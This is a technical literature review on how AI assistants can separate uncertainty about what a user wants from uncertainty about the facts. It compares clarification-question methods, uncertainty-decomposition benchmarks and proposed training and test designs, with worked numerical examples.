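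In 59.9% of the cases where a rewritten request scored below the original, the agent acted on what the user said but got at least one stated requirement wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user had never mentioned, so silent guesses about unstated wishes were not the main cause of the lower scores either. In another 11.2%, the user had asked for a draft or a review and the agent correctly stopped, but the automatic check counted this as a failure. These proportions depend on a simulated user and a language model's labels, and they count every case equally, regardless of how many points it lost.

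### OpenAI's written rules

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes the risk of misunderstanding a task from the risk of making errors while carrying it out. Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should identify where its actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and check with the user when that seems warranted.

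This is close to the value-of-information rule, since it makes asking depend on whether a different reading would change the action. In the desktop example, an assistant can inspect the files to learn what they contain and whether copies exist, but that may not reveal which ones the user wants to keep.

The Model Spec also allows an assistant to proceed on an assumption if it does so openly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in the February 2025 version. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) similarly separates research agents that ask, those that state an assumption and continue, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap in the request. For a research report, a stated assumption may serve almost as well as a question, because the user can read it and request a new version. Before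 deleting files, the assistant would have to state the assumption and give the user time to object, which amounts to asking.

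## Which existing methods keep a separate estimate of what the user wants?

The Model Spec's advice helps only if an assistant can recognise that it is guessing about what the user wants. Several methods give language models an explicit estimate of this uncertainty, as a score, a list of possible goals or a prediction of how much a question would help. Most don't include a similar estimate for uncertainty about the facts. They either assume that the assistant can see the state of the world or don't separate doubts about it from other reasons an action might fail.

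### Splitting the uncertainty about an answer

A language model may be uncertain how to answer "Who is the president of this country?" because it is unclear which country the user means, or because the model lacks information about that country's president. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates these two causes. The model first writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", each of which specifies one meaning of the question. It then answers the question once with each clarification, and the method averages the resulting probabilities.

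The method measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. If Y is the answer and C the clarification, the entropy of the averaged answer splits exactly into two parts:

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. I(Y; C), the *mutual information*, is how much that uncertainty would fall on average if the model learned which reading was right. The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the reading is known.

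Suppose a question has two equally likely readings. The model gives answer A a probability of 1 under the first reading, and gives A and B ½ each under the second. Averaging gives A a probability of ¾ and B a probability of ¼, so the total uncertainty is −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.81 bits. If the reading is known, the uncertainty is 0 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second, an average of 0.50. The remaining 0.31 bits are uncertainty about which reading the user meant.

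Hou and colleagues also tried the more common way of splitting uncertainty, which compares the predictions of several models. They used a simplified version that varied only the examples in ChatGPT's prompt. Its estimate of ambiguity was almost the same for ambiguous questions as for clear ones.

The second part of the split is harder to interpret than the first. Hou and colleagues treat it as the model's lack of knowledge because they assume that ambiguity is the only other source of uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for questions about presidents, but if a traveller asks whether "the flight" will be late, the second part also includes the chance of fog, which the model could not look up.

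The first part can also miss an ambiguity. If the model has no information about the presidents of two countries, its predictions may be the same for both. The mutual information is then zero, even though looking up the answer requires knowing which country the user means.

The uncertainty that remains after learning what the user wants also can't be treated as uncertainty about the world alone. In case C of the meeting-room example, the assistant gives probability 0.75 to the colleague wanting quiet and 0.7 to the east room being quiet, and its total uncertainty about which room is right is 0.97 bits. Learning the colleague's wish would remove 0.09 bits and leave 0.88, but checking the rooms alone would remove only 0.16. The other 0.72 bits of the total disappear only when the assistant learns both. To find out how much a check would reveal, a system would have to repeat the calculation,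 varying the possible facts instead of the readings.

### Simulating the user's reply

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) presents Intent-Sim, a method that measures how unclear a request is without comparing answers. The model writes one clarifying question and then ten replies a user might give. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups is the estimate of intent uncertainty.

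In one example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. The clarifying question is whether the user means awards she won or was nominated for. Of the simulated replies, 80% say awards won and 20% say nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. In another example, a translator has to know whether a "trunk" is part of a car or a large chest. The replies split 60 to 40, for an entropy of 0.97 bits.

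Intent-Sim can detect an ambiguity even if the model knows none of the possible answers. But it counts ambiguities that don't matter, because two readings add to the entropy even when they lead to the same answer. It also can find only the ambiguities that its one question addresses.

Zhang and Choi want to find requests that the model would get wrong without clarification and right with it. Such a request must be ambiguous, and the model must have enough knowledge to use the reply. The small model LLaMA-2 7B did not meet the second condition when translating ambiguous sentences into French. It chose the right translation 50.0% of the time without clarification and 43.2% with it, so asking would not have helped, even when the sentence was unclear. Zhang and Choi attribute this result to the model's poor command of other languages.

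In tests on six combinations of task and model, all using older models, Intent-Sim scored between 0.501 and 0.628 at picking out the requests that clarification would improve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was the best of four methods in four of the six combinations, but sometimes only narrowly. On factual questions with GPT-3, for example, it scored 0.628, while measuring how much the model's answers varied scored 0.625.

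### Two scores from one prompt

Both of these methods need the model to produce many outputs for each request, which is slow for an agent that takes dozens of steps. Matsnev, whose shopping agent might be unsure for unrelated reasons, proposes a method that needs only a change to the prompt. At every step, the agent writes:

1. its reasoning
2. a *request uncertainty* from 0 to 1, with an explanation
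3. its next action
4. an *action confidence* from 0 to 1, with an explanation

The prompt defines three points on the first scale. A score of 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the score is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. The agent gives this first score before choosing an action, so that it considers whether the request is complete before it acts. Both scores stay in the agent's history, where it can refer to them later.

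The action confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely the action is to make progress, assuming the agent has understood the task. It excludes doubt about the request but combines all other doubts. It can be low because the agent doesn't know what is in stock, because the products are hard to compare or because the agent is bad at using the website. Low action confidence doesn't prompt the agent to check anything or otherwise change what it does next, because only the request uncertainty triggers a rule.

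Matsnev tested the method on household tasks in a text-based simulation and shopping tasks in a simulated online store. In half of the tasks, he removed a detail, such as a product's colour or the place where a mug should go. An agent that asked for clarification on one of these tasks received the full instructions. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted 100 tasks of each type with each method.

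The main measure was the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P (*precision*) is the share of the agent's requests for clarification that were warranted and R (*recall*) is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. The table gives averages over the five models, and its last row shows what an agent would score by asking on every task.

| Method | F1 on household tasks | F1 on shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
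| One confidence score | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One confidence score, kept in the history | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate request and action scores | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On household tasks, separate scores improved F1 by 73% over the first method and 36% over the second. They compared less well with asking every time, but F1 favors that strategy, which makes the right decision on only half the tasks. With separate scores, the agents decided correctly on 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shopping tasks, which is no better than chance.

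GPT-5.1 asked questions on only about 11% of the incomplete shopping tasks, and most of its questions were on tasks with nothing removed. This may be because even a complete shopping request leaves many things open, such as the brand, so an agent can't easily tell which omissions matter to the user. GLM-4.7 was the only model that did well on shopping, with an F1 of 0.76.

The request scores also meant different things in different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75, DeepSeek's F1 on household tasks rose from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.07. A developer would have to set the threshold separately for each model.

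Separate scores slightly reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. Across all the study's benchmarks, including three with no details removed, the average was 28.6% with one score, 27.8% with one score kept in the history and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev suggests that the agents spent their limited reasoning on whether the request was complete and had less left for the task. He found this pattern when he read the failures, but differences of about one point could also be chance.

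The agents' action confidence was far too high with all three methods. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the method and benchmark. Asking for two numbers let the agents report that a request was unclear, but it didn't make the numbers accurate. Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty instead of relying on prompts.

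### Weighing a question before asking it

A score for request uncertainty doesn't tell an agent what the user might mean or what to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a weighted list of possible intents instead. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows when it answers questions:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.
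2. The model drafts an answer and rates it under each possible meaning. The weighted average of the ratings is the value of answering now.
3. The model drafts five clarifying questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it simulates the user's reply, revises the weights and drafts a new answer. The value of asking is the average rating of these new answers, minus a penalty if the user has to read or write too much.
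4. If the best question is worth more than answering now, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise it answers.

One test question is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose REVOIR gives the original film a weight of 0.7 and the remake 0.3, and that the right name is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" then has an expected value of 0.7. Asking which film the user means would lead to the right name, so if the penalty for asking is 0.2, asking has an expected value of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This is higher than 0.7, so REVOIR asks.

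The decision changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, or 0.3 here. If a correction carries a penalty of 0.2, answering at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94. That is more than asking is worth, so REVOIR answers and lets the user object if the answer is wrong. This works for film trivia, but not for actions like deleting files, where an assistant can't rely on a correction to undo a mistake.

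Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with a separate correct answer for each meaning. One language model played the user, and another rated each final answer from 0 to 1. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. "Exchanges" are the agent's questions plus the user's corrections. The first two methods had the largest word allowance in the study.

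| Method | Exchanges, no corrections allowed | Rating | Exchanges, corrections allowed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Ask what reduces intent uncertainty most | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Ask until intent uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

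The second and third methods use the same kind of weighted list as REVOIR, but they try to reduce uncertainty about the intent even when this wouldn't improve the answer. They asked many more questions when users could make corrections, and their answers were no better. REVOIR was the only method in the table that needed fewer exchanges once corrections were possible. But its advantage in answer quality was small, and ordinary reasoning did slightly better when the user could correct it.

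REVOIR gave better answers than agents that used ordinary reasoning, both with the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary agents asked very few questions. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason didn't help them much. At the higher reasoning settings they asked even fewer questions, and their answers improved only sometimes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the extra reasoning went into composing an answer rather than deciding whether to ask.

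When answering directly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several meanings at once instead of guessing one or asking the user. For the question about Santa, it named actors from five productions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. The rating system favoured these answers because it didn't penalise length. Many users would probably still prefer a list to a clarifying question when they ask something short and factual, but an agent that has to book one flight can't act on several meanings at once.

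The second test, ADAPT, involves preparing meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or wanting drinks served first. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. An agent trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR, which suggests that how REVOIR used the replies mattered as well as the questions.

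REVOIR keeps an explicit belief only about the user's intent. Its formal model includes the state of the world but assumes that the agent can observe it. In the question-answering task, the relevant facts come from the language model, and the method doesn't represent uncertainty about them. The model rates a draft answer by whether it addresses the assumed meaning of the question. It has no reference answer to check the facts against, so an answer with the wrong name can get a high rating. For example, an agent using REVOIR might ask which film the user meant, learn that it was the 1947 one, and still confidently name the wrong actor.

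In ADAPT, REVOIR also asks all its questions before it starts cooking. If it opened the fridge and found no non-dairy milk, it couldn't ask what the user would like instead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave mixing questions and actions to future work.

### Inferring a goal from actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that learns what a person wants from both their words and their actions. In one game, the person wants one of four gems, which may be behind locked doors, and might say, "Can you pass me the red key?" when several keys are red. The assistant starts with equal probabilities for the gems. After each step, it updates them as in the original assistance game, but uses the person's words as well as their moves. It then picks up the key that is most useful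 on average, given these probabilities.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues update the assistant's estimate using only what the person does and says. The assistant's model of the person includes a plan for both of them, so if it also counted its own actions as evidence, it might infer from having stood still that the person wanted a gem they could get without help. The assistant can always see where the keys, doors and gems are, so it is uncertain only about the person.

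Checking every possible goal works with four gems but not with thousands. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a neural network to predict the goal. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. The person can see a plan of the house but the assistant can't, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. They earn 1 point for each block either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

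The network has four outputs. Two of them suggest the assistant's next action and estimate how many points will follow, as in AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. The other two are new:

- For each location in the grid, the network gives the probability that the finished house has each type of block there.
- It also predicts what the person will do next.

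The assistant uses both predictions to simulate the results of possible actions before choosing one. The real plan is available during training, so the system can correct the network's predictions about the house directly.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn from the points alone both what the person wanted and how to help. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. In tests with a simulated person, the method's best version built 7.2% of the house, while the assistant with separate predictions built 27.0%. With that assistant, the simulated person had to place or remove 158 blocks, down from about 200.

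In a study, human players rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the remaining extra blocks itself.

The prediction clearly represents what the user wants, but it only gives separate probabilities for each location, so it can't show how the materials at different locations are related. If the assistant assigns equal probability to an all-stone house and an all-wood house, it predicts a 50% chance of each material at every location, the same prediction it would make for a house with the two materials mixed at random. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid much of this problem because the network makes a new prediction after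 every move, and one stone block from the player could change its predictions for all the others.

The assistant can see the whole grid and knows what each of its own actions will do. The only uncertain part of the world is the player's next move, which the network predicts separately. The assistant has no hidden facts to check, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could choose between checking a fact and watching the player.

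### Goals that change during a conversation

The player in AssistanceZero has a fixed plan from the start, but people talking to an assistant often don't. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who first asks for cake ingredients, later specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and then adds that it must contain no dairy. The paper defines an *open-universe assistance game*, which replaces the single hidden goal of the original assistance game with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation.

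Their method for playing such games, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals in plain language and remove those that no longer fit. The model ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs. The more plausible set in each pair gets two win points, and the other gets two loss points. If the two are equally plausible, each gets one win point, and if they are equally implausible, each gets one loss point. A set's score is its win points divided by its total points, so a set with 4 win points and 2 loss points scores 4/6, or about 0.67. The agent acts on sets with high, stable scores and can ask about the others.

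People can read these goals, so the agent's view of the user is easy to inspect. But the scores are win rates, not probabilities that a set is correct, so two sets that can't both be right might each score 0.67. An agent would need a further step to calculate the value of a question from these scores.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions, using rephrased versions of the possible answers as the goals. When the correct goal was among the candidates, comparing pairs found it every time, while asking the model to choose or to state probabilities directly succeeded 56–63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the alternatives. The main difficulty was therefore generating the correct goal, since no method can choose a goal that isn't on the list. The same limit applies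 to REVOIR's five possible meanings.

GOOD was also tested on shopping, household and programming tasks with simulated users. In each, at least one version matched or beat agents that used the conversation or a summary of it, though it used somewhat more computation. Language models did the scoring. One measure explicitly penalised agents that showed no reasoning about goals, so GOOD's large lead on that measure was expected.

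Ma and colleagues first describe a grocery agent that doesn't know what the shop has in stock and has to search for it. When they turn to the shopper's goals, they assume that the agent can see everything relevant about the environment, because they want to focus on preferences. The resulting model can represent doubt about whether the shopper wants a dairy-free cake, but not about whether the shop sells dairy-free butter.

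### Learning the value of a question directly

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, take a different approach, in which the agent has no explicit belief about the user's goal. They train a small additional network, the *controller*, to predict how much better a task will turn out if the agent asks a particular question. They define this quantity as

value of the question = expected result after asking − expected result of letting the agent carry on.

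To measure a question's value, they stop a simulated task partway through and run it several times from that point with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent first asks the question, such as what the travel date is, and in others it carries on as normal. If it succeeds in 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, the question's value is 30 percentage points. The controller learns to predict these differences from the conversation so far. After training, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

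The method compares asking the user with what the agent would actually do otherwise, which may include using its tools. This indirectly helps it distinguish questions for the user from facts to look up. Suppose an airline agent could ask for a ticket number or find it in the records. If the agent reliably looks up the number on its own, asking adds nothing, and the controller should learn not to ask. Asking whether "later" means this evening or next week would still be useful, because no record contains the answer.

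But the controller learns about the agent's habits as well as where the information is. If the agent is bad at searching the records, asking the traveller for the ticket number will improve its results, so the controller will learn to ask. The prediction doesn't show whether the question helps because only the user knows the answer or because the agent is bad at looking it up. Huang and colleagues partly address this by training the agent and the controller together, so that the predictions change as the agent improves. When they stopped updating the controller after its initial training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they tried.

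With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Its lead was much smaller in some other settings. On airline customer service, it scored 35.0% and Intent-Sim scored 33.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Huang and colleagues also tried choosing which questions to practise on by how much the replies would reveal about the user. The agent did worse than when questions were chosen without this guidance, by 3.3 points on airline tasks and 2.0 points on telecoms tasks. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

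### What represents the facts?

| Method | What represents the wish | What represents the facts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input clarification ensembling | Several readings of the request | The uncertainty left once the reading is fixed | What a check would reveal |
| Intent-Sim | The spread of simulated replies | Nothing | Any estimate of the facts |
| Matsnev's two scores | A score for how incomplete the request is | Part of a general confidence score | Possible readings, and a separate score for facts |
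| REVOIR | A weighted list of intents | A state the agent can see, or the model's own knowledge | Doubt about the facts |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant | A probability for each goal | A state the agent can see | Hidden facts |
| AssistanceZero | Probabilities for each block of the house | A visible grid and a prediction of the player's next move | Hidden facts |
| GOOD | A changing list of goals with win rates | An environment assumed to be visible | Hidden facts |
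| CLEAT | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit | Both beliefs |

Assuming that the agent can see the relevant facts makes these systems much simpler. An agent that is unsure only about what the user wants just has to compare asking with acting. If some facts are hidden too, it also has to consider every search it could make and every order in which it could search and ask. The system that Li and colleagues tested on airline and retail tasks limits this problem by settling the user's goal before it searches the database. This works badly when the search would show which questions are worth asking, as with the website that had data only for 2024.

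Adding a second estimate for the facts would still not be enough if the agent treated the two estimates as unrelated. In the meeting-room example, the message "Book me the east room" connected the colleague's wish to the facts. An assistant that ignored this connection would lose 2 points by asking and checking when it could have just booked the room.

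## How could two separate estimates be trained and checked?

Researchers have tried most of the training signals and tests that two separate estimates would need, but one at a time, and usually on other kinds of uncertainty. Apparently nobody has yet combined them to separate uncertainty about what people want from uncertainty about the world, so a full training scheme and a full test remain proposals. The established results mostly show ways this can fail, such as two outputs with different names measuring the same thing, or a model recognising an unclear request without asking about it.

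### Training each estimate on its own evidence

The simplest proposal is to train each estimate on evidence that bears on it alone. Users' answers and corrections would train the estimate of intent, and observed outcomes would train the estimate of the world.

In case C of the meeting-room example, the assistant gives probability 0.75 to the colleague wanting quiet and 0.7 to the east room being quiet. Suppose it asks and learns that the colleague wants light. A standard penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the assistant gave to the true answer. In this case that is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. If the colleague had wanted quiet, the penalty would have been 0.42 bits. Either way, training on this penalty adjusts only the estimate of intent. When the assistant looks at the rooms, its estimate of the world gets a similar penalty.

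Whether a booking succeeds is much less informative. The assistant's confidence in the east room is 0.6 in cases A, B and C, so training on booking success can't distinguish them. If the assistant's probabilities in case C are accurate, it misjudged the wish in 44% of failed bookings and the room in 56%.

Corrections can be just as unclear. A colleague who replies "No, the other room" may be correcting a mistake about what they wanted or a mistake about the world, so the assistant would need to find out which before training on the reply. It also learns what users meant only when it asks or they object. To get a more representative sample, developers could have it ask the user and check the facts in a small random share of cases, including ones where its uncertainty is low.

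*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes a system that uses separate training targets for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The paper also cites a proof that nobody can recover the two from a model's predicted probabilities alone, which is a good reason to use outside evidence. In one set of runs, the two estimates were distinct, with a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.21. But the epistemic estimate was not much use, because its correlation with the model's errors was below 0.03.

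An assistant trained on separate evidence about wishes and facts should still track how the two are related. After the message "Book me the east room", two combinations of wish and fact remain, each with probability ½. An assistant that stores only two separate 50% estimates gives each of the four combinations a probability of ¼. Once the wish and the fact are both known, its penalty is 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for an assistant that gives ½ to each of the two remaining combinations. Some training examples therefore need labels for both the wish and the fact, with a penalty based on the probability the assistant gave to that combination.

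### Finding out what raters believed

The votes for the bus and the tram did not show whether raters had different wishes or different information. A developer could ask each rater which route they preferred and how long they thought each route would take. If the people who chose the tram thought it was faster, their votes would be consistent with wanting the fastest route. The time estimates would supply some of the information about raters' beliefs that Lang and colleagues' method needs. Raters might adjust their stated beliefs to justify their votes, so the developer could ask half of them the factual question first and see whether the order changed their answers.

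A randomised comparison relies less on what raters report about themselves. Suppose a developer shows a verified traffic report to 200 raters and withholds it from another 200. If 85% of those who saw the report choose the bus, compared with 60% of those who didn't, the report has raised support for the bus by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

The way facts are presented to raters also affects their judgments. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's output, looking especially at the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Raters relied on the fact-checker too much when they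 saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quotations.

Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% accuracy by using the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and the judgments of raters who were shown evidence otherwise. But with practice, raters stopped benefiting from the evidence, and help that pointed to an answer made them less accurate. A preference study would probably do better to show raters the traffic report than an AI's conclusion that the bus is faster. It would also have to allow for errors in the "verified" facts, since even the best method here was wrong about 9% of the time. Jain and colleagues did not measure preferences, so their results don't show how many votes such evidence would change.

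*RLHS* changed what raters knew by showing them outcomes. In its shopping experiment, each simulated customer had a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, so the researchers could calculate the true value of each purchase. It was −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. When raters judged the conversation before learning the outcome, training raised their satisfaction but pushed the true value below zero. When they saw a simulated outcome first, training raised both their satisfaction and the true value.

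The customers' requirements were the same in both conditions, which makes this a good example of holding wishes fixed while changing what raters know. But the same language model played the raters and simulated the outcomes. *RLHS* also reports a separate study in which people were more satisfied and made better purchases when they used the hindsight version of the resulting chatbots.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters sometimes make up a preference on the spot, so some votes may not reflect a settled wish. They found that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful. To check for this, a developer could ask the same rater to repeat some comparisons without new information. If votes change about as often as they do after a traffic report, the report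 probably had little effect.

Another proposal is to write training examples in matched pairs. In the first pair, the visitor wants the fastest route in both examples, but roadworks affect the tram in only one. In the second, the traffic is the same, but one visitor wants the fastest route and the other wants the cheapest. Training would penalise the intent estimate for changing within the first pair, and the world estimate for changing within the second.

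This works only if the request gives no information about the fact that changes. A colleague who knows the building and asks for the east room probably wants something that room has, so new information about the room should change the estimate of what they want. To avoid this, researchers could write the request first and then choose the facts at random.

### Why two names don't prove there are two estimates

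Research on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty shows that a system can easily produce two estimates that carry nearly the same information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested image classifiers that split their total uncertainty into these two parts. They ranked the images by each estimate and compared the rankings using *rank correlation*, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

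On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods that produced both. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. An image with high aleatoric uncertainty nearly always had high epistemic uncertainty too. A developer who collected more data when epistemic uncertainty was high and gave up when aleatoric uncertainty was high would often have done both on the same images.

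Some correlation was inevitable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 when they paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a separate measure of how unusual an image was. But that measure had been tuned on the same kinds of image corruption as the test, and it lost its advantage when the corruption became more severe.

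Later work has been more encouraging, but it has also shown that correlation is a poor test of whether two estimates are separate. If two causes of uncertainty tend to occur together, accurate estimates of them will be correlated, while unrelated random numbers would have a correlation near zero even though they measure nothing.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods of estimating the two uncertainties in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took inputs from 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes themselves, so they could calculate the true amount of each uncertainty. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of explanations that still fit the data, the true amounts of the two uncertainties had a correlation of 0.42. For most methods, the correlation between the two estimates exceeded the true correlation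 by no more than 0.15, although for one method it did so by 0.58. When the definition also counted the model's own errors, the excess was larger, ranging from 0.09 to 0.71.

Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, on the first definition, the problem is less severe than the 2024 results suggested. Their study isn't a direct repeat of the earlier test, because they studied numerical predictions from tables rather than image classification. The methods with the least excess correlation were not always the most accurate. Rank correlations between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric.

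Part of the trouble may come from the formula that splits the total uncertainty. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show that some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values are impossible when a system compares a limited number of models. For example, when the system is very confident, the aleatoric part must be larger, whatever the real source of doubt. Comparing more models reduces the range of impossible values. Hou and colleagues use the same formula for unclear questions, with readings of the question in place of models, so their split may have similar limits when there are only a few readings.

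The names of scores can also be misleading in work on language models. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for "input ambiguity", "knowledge gaps" and randomness in producing the answer. The input ambiguity score is based on whether the model's answers differ when a question is rephrased without changing its meaning. One example asks which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on a particular date. The question has only one sensible reading, yet its ambiguity score is 0.72. A user could not lower that score by explaining what they meant, because it reflects the model's sensitivity to wording.

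Taparia and colleagues' knowledge score predicted wrong answers to trivia questions no better than chance (0.499 and 0.498, where 0.5 is chance). They acknowledge that the three sources overlap and present the scores as a diagnostic aid.

### A crossed test

A better test changes one cause at a time and looks at both estimates. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) is the closest existing example. It reports two experiments on image classifiers and other models. One varied the amount of training data from 1% to 100%, which should change epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty alone. The other shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should do the reverse.

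Each estimate has to follow its own cause and ignore the other. The second requirement is essential, because an estimate of total uncertainty would follow both causes without separating anything. The researchers combine the requirements in one error score:

error = ¼ × (|ρ(u_a, U_a) − 1| + |ρ(u_e, U_e) − 1| + |ρ(u_a, U_e)| + |ρ(u_e, U_a)|)

Here u_a and u_e are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, ρ is a correlation, and U_a and U_e are the true amounts. The researchers infer the true amounts from how much accuracy falls in each experiment. A perfect system scores 0, while one that reported total uncertainty as both estimates could score 0.5.

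The best method on ImageNet scored 0.248, an average of three good results and one nearly complete failure. Both estimates followed their own causes almost perfectly, and the epistemic estimate hardly responded to shuffled labels, with a correlation of 0.015. But the aleatoric estimate, which should not have responded to the amount of training data, had a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of having less of it. de Jong and colleagues also note that the score describes whole datasets, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the estimates are right for any one image.

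The same design could test whether the assistant separates uncertainty about wishes from uncertainty about facts. The request would be either "Book the quiet room", which is clear, or "Book the better room", where "better" could mean quieter or lighter. The assistant would either have an up-to-date description of the rooms or have to check them. The figures below are invented and give the entropy of each estimate in bits.

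| Request | Rooms | Passing system: intent | Passing system: world | Failing system: intent | Failing system: world | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Described | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Book |
| Ambiguous | Described | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Ask |
| Clear | Unknown | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Check |
| Ambiguous | Unknown | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Ask and check |

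The failing system's intent estimate rises by 0.60 when the request becomes ambiguous, as it should, but it also wrongly rises by 0.40 when only the rooms are unknown. A test that used only the first and last rows would miss this error, because all four estimates rise between those rows.

Two more cases would strengthen the test. In one, the colleague says that either room will do. The assistant may then choose differently from run to run, but it has no reason to ask or check, so both estimates should stay low. In the other, a colleague who knows the building writes "Book me the east room". Both estimates should stay near 1 bit, but revealing either the wish or the facts should bring both close to 0.

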